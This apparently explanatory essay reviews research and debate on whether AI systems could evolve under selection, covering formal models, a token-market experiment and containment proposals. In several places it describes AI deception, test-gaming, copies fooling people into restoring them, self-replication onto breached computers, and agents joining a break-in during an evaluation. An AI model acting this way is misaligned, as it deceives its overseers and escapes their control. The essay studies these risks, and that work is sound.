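Boudry discusses Tierra, a simulated ecosystem in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, without anyone scoring them. It has produced parasites, parasites that exploit other parasites, and deception. Tierra is safe because it runs in a sealed environment, but it shows that selfish behaviour can evolve in software that has no goals.

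The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests whether the new version works better. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem, partly because the agents also get better at modifying themselves. Boudry replies that humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, so the system is still a breeding programme.

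The PNAS paper also argues that domestication is a misleading comparison because farmers select for traits like milk yield, which don't help a cow escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which lets humans control other animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves in a game, while a coding agent can change the software on the computer that runs it. The chess example shows that skill does not create a wish to escape, but it is little evidence of how well people could contain an agent that acquired such a wish in some other way.

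A further objection is that nobody centrally controls how AI systems are copied. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the people who do so may prefer a model that attracts attention, evades filters or attacks computers. Boudry compares these users to medieval farmers and dog owners, who bred animals for many purposes without a central plan. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all evolve in one direction. But users with different purposes may still favour some of the same traits. Most pay for computing power, for example, so they have a reason to prefer models that use less of it.

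### Testing and deception

Boudry published a shorter version of his essay in PNAS as *Domesticated, Not Feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding could go wrong even with humans in control. As AI systems become more complex, evaluators will have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

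In a second essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes this risk but notes that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a badly bred dog can hurt only the people near it, whereas a company may run a flawed model in millions of places at once.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems that deceive people gain leverage over them, and could use it to acquire new abilities, including the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Boudry thinks current language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing and so produce lies where a human character would lie. He argues that deception in the biological sense requires the deceiver to have something at stake, as a moth's genes do when a false pattern on its wings keeps it alive. In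 his view, a language model has no such stake because successfully deceiving people doesn't affect whether it will spread.

This seems to conflict with Boudry's first essay, where he says AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If so, deception does affect which models survive. Selecting against the deception that companies notice should make models more honest on the whole, but it also favours any deception they miss. Boudry cites improving scores on alignment tests as evidence that domestication is working. These scores are some evidence, but a model that had learned to behave well only during tests would also score highly.

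Müller and colleagues fall back on the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want immediate regulation because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more burning of fossil fuels and, he says, tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But he allows for a narrower principle against catastrophes and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so both sides recommend much the same thing for the most dangerous case.

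### What formal models add

Much of this debate relies on competing analogies. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who warned of an AI catastrophe had not put their argument into a formal model, as climate scientists do. Several models of AI evolution now exist, including Harris's. Harris expects humans to control the reproduction of AI systems, at least at first.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model a family of identical agents that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two choices, and it is the same choice for every copy. Copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce, and the others leave no descendants. If p is the probability that the environment rewards the task, f is the share of copies that choose the task, and each successful copy leaves m descendants,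 then

long-run growth rate = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. Brennan and colleagues use the example of an environment that rewards the task 80% of the time. If each successful copy leaves two descendants, the results are:

| Share of copies choosing the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Typical growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
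| 90% | 74% | 16% |
| 100% | 80% | Extinct once the environment rewards the rule |

An individual copy has the best chance of reproducing if it always chooses the task, but a family in which every copy does so will eventually die out. Selection therefore favours a family that divides its copies between the two choices. This holds only if all the copies face the same conditions at the same time. If each copy had an independent 80% chance of being rewarded for the task, the fastest-growing family would always choose the task.

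In the model, selection does not inherently favour selfishness. It eliminates rule-breaking if people never reward it, but eliminates rule-following if the training environment rewards only finished tasks. In the second case, the surviving agents will break the rule when they later work among people. Brennan and colleagues point out that a badly designed environment can therefore produce undesirable behaviour as effectively as a good one produces desirable behaviour.

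Brennan and colleagues also study agents that learn how often the environment rewards each choice. An agent that has seen 10 rewards for the task and 40 for the rule would choose the task 20% of the time. After 30 more rewards in an environment that rewards only tasks, it would do so 50% of the time (40 out of 80). An agent with ten times as much experience would need 300 such rewards to change as much. Forgetting makes good conduct less durable. If the first agent remembered only its latest 50 rewards, it would choose the task about 68% of the time after the same 30 rewards. The researchers illustrated the effects of training and memory with small neural networks, but they don't claim that large language models work the same way.

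### When helping people raises fitness

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find that selection can favour AI systems that help people at some cost to their own reproduction. This can happen when copies share the same weights and computers and may therefore all fail together. If people then restore the copies that have been helpful, helping works as a kind of insurance.

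A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. In 80% of generations nothing goes wrong, and a self-directed copy leaves 2 descendants while a helpful one leaves 1.5. In the other 20%, every copy fails, and people restore the helpful ones, which leave 1 descendant each. Self-directed copies may also recover, either by fooling people into restoring them or by restoring themselves. The share of helpful copies at which a family grows fastest depends on how well they do this:

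| Descendants of each self-directed copy after a failure | Share of helpful copies that selection favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 53% |
| 0.5 or more | 0% |

Helpfulness disappears once self-directed copies recover half as well as helpful ones. In the full model, Lo and Zhao also find that selection favours AI systems that are not helpful at all if people judge AI systems too inaccurately or if AI systems become too good at restoring themselves.

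People may also stop checking which systems have been helpful, because checking takes time and money, and everyone benefits from more helpful AI systems whether or not they check. Selection among humans can then favour those who leave the checking to others. Punishing self-directed systems more harshly isn't a simple solution, because harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply or that evade control.

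These results support Boudry and Friederich's view that control over reproduction matters more than intelligence, and Müller and colleagues' worry that this control could weaken. But Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI activity harms people and do not derive this from selection, so their model can't show whether such systems would attack anyone.

Boudry's reassurance also relies partly on time, because he thinks a drive for self-preservation must either be programmed or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection. AI systems might need far fewer generations than animals, because they can pass on what they learn. Using a separate model of the speed of adaptation, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds that populations generally adapt faster when individuals inherit what their parents learned, and faster still when they can generate several variants of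 themselves and keep the best, provided that learning is effective enough.

Faster adaptation is harmful if the agents are working towards the wrong target. In the example of the task and the rule, suppose the agents wrongly conclude from their own evaluation that the environment rewards the task 95% of the time. A family that adapted perfectly to this figure would grow by only 5% per generation instead of 21%. Selection on real results could eventually correct the error, but Lo and Zhao show that the correction may be slow, and that trying more variants only brings the family to the wrong target sooner.

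### An undesirable trait that nobody selected

Pilgrim and colleagues found such an effect in real language models. In their arithmetic market, charging agents for tokens also made their answers less accurate. The table compares the two markets with the neutral condition, which had no selection. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| | Fined for errors | Charged for tokens | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
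| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Original agents (of 20) with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents descended from the most successful original | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The payment rules explain why selection was so strong. In the token market, an agent that used 309 tokens to earn 100 units lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. It could avoid a loss only by using 100 tokens or fewer. In the market with fines, an agent gained 100 units for a correct answer and lost a net 400 for a wrong one, so it had to answer more than 80% of problems correctly to make a profit.

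Accuracy and token use are correlated traits because writing out the steps of a long calculation uses tokens and makes a language model more likely to get it right. By the last rounds, prompts in the token market told agents to act as "a silent calculator" and show no reasoning. The correlation was about equally strong in all three conditions, so it came from the model and not from a particular market.

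Comparison with the neutral condition shows which changes selection caused. Final accuracy was clearly higher with fines than in the neutral condition, and clearly lower with token charges, so selection must have affected accuracy in both cases. Selection also reduced token use in the token market. However, token use did not rise clearly more under fines than in the neutral condition, so that increase may have come from the way the model reworded the prompts.

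Pilgrim and colleagues say the agents in the token market resembled Hendrycks's selfish AI systems, because they kept their own costs low while giving useless answers. But the agents did not deceive anyone, and had no need to, because the market paid for every answer without checking it. They could not attack each other either, because they interacted only by competing for survival. The experiment shows that selection can produce an undesirable trait by accident, but it cannot show whether competition favours deception or violence.

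The token market was also a breeder scenario, since the researchers wrote the payment rule and controlled all the copying. Their control of reproduction did not prevent the loss of accuracy, because they had rewarded something other than accuracy. In a real market, customers who checked the answers would stop paying for wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues are more concerned about tasks where people can't check the answers or don't bother to.

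A trait can therefore be harmful without being selfish. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao make a related claim in the title of their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. If they are right, evidence that developers select against selfishness would not be enough to show that AI evolution is safe.

Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which cooperation could increase under similar selection. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a donor game, in which a player gives up resources so that another can receive more than the giver lost. After each of ten generations, the more successful half of the agents survived and gave advice to new agents, which wrote their own strategies. Cooperation increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o.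 The models are now old, and the experiment had no neutral condition, so the changes may have come from how each model wrote new strategies instead of from selection. Still, the results are not evidence that competition pushes all language models towards selfishness.

### Copying without supervision

Both sides in PNAS agree that selection would be most dangerous among AI systems that reproduced outside human control. Müller and colleagues cite two recent preprints as evidence that this could happen soon. In the first, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. In the second, language models used security flaws to break into other computers and copied themselves onto them.

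This shows an ability to copy, which selection requires. The copies must also differ, pass on their differences and keep reproducing long enough to compete. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying they describe did not result from evolution, and they do not report a population that has sustained itself outside human control.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties before releasing a system that acts autonomously:

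- the ability to replicate or start new instances without human help
- lasting changes to prompts, memories, tools or code that new instances can inherit
- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning itself
- selection pressure from rewards, market success or evading removal
- access to an outside environment, such as web browsers or cloud computers.

Many systems already have some of these five. Rana and Singh mention an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs, which would provide variation and perhaps inheritance. The danger depends on a system having all five, so a test of copying alone would not reveal it.

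A few escapes need not lead to sustained evolution. If an escaped agent makes an average of 0.9 copies that last long enough to copy themselves, its line should die out after about nine more copies on average. But any of those copies might change in a way that let it spread faster than defenders removed it. If each copy had a 1% chance of changing in this way, at most 9% of escapes would produce such a variant. If defenders found copies sooner, so that each made an average of only 0.5 lasting copies, an escape would lead to one more copy on average and the risk would be at most 1%.

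Defenders also affect which variants survive. Müller and his co-authors warn in their original paper that imperfect containment would favour the systems best at avoiding it, just as widespread antibiotic use favours resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eradicate. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently, and points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He admits that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but thinks feral AI would be different because it would have to compete with obedient AI systems that people could use to hunt it down.

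This defence holds only if the obedient systems stay obedient. In the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's August report, which Brennan and colleagues summarise. The agents' assigned tasks concerned cybersecurity, not reproduction.

Müller and his co-authors want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary. Rana and Singh suggest more specific limits. Developers would have to prevent agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision, test their own ability to shut the agents down, and record which prompts, memories and modifications each version inherited. These records would let investigators see whether a harmful trait was becoming more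 common from one version to the next.
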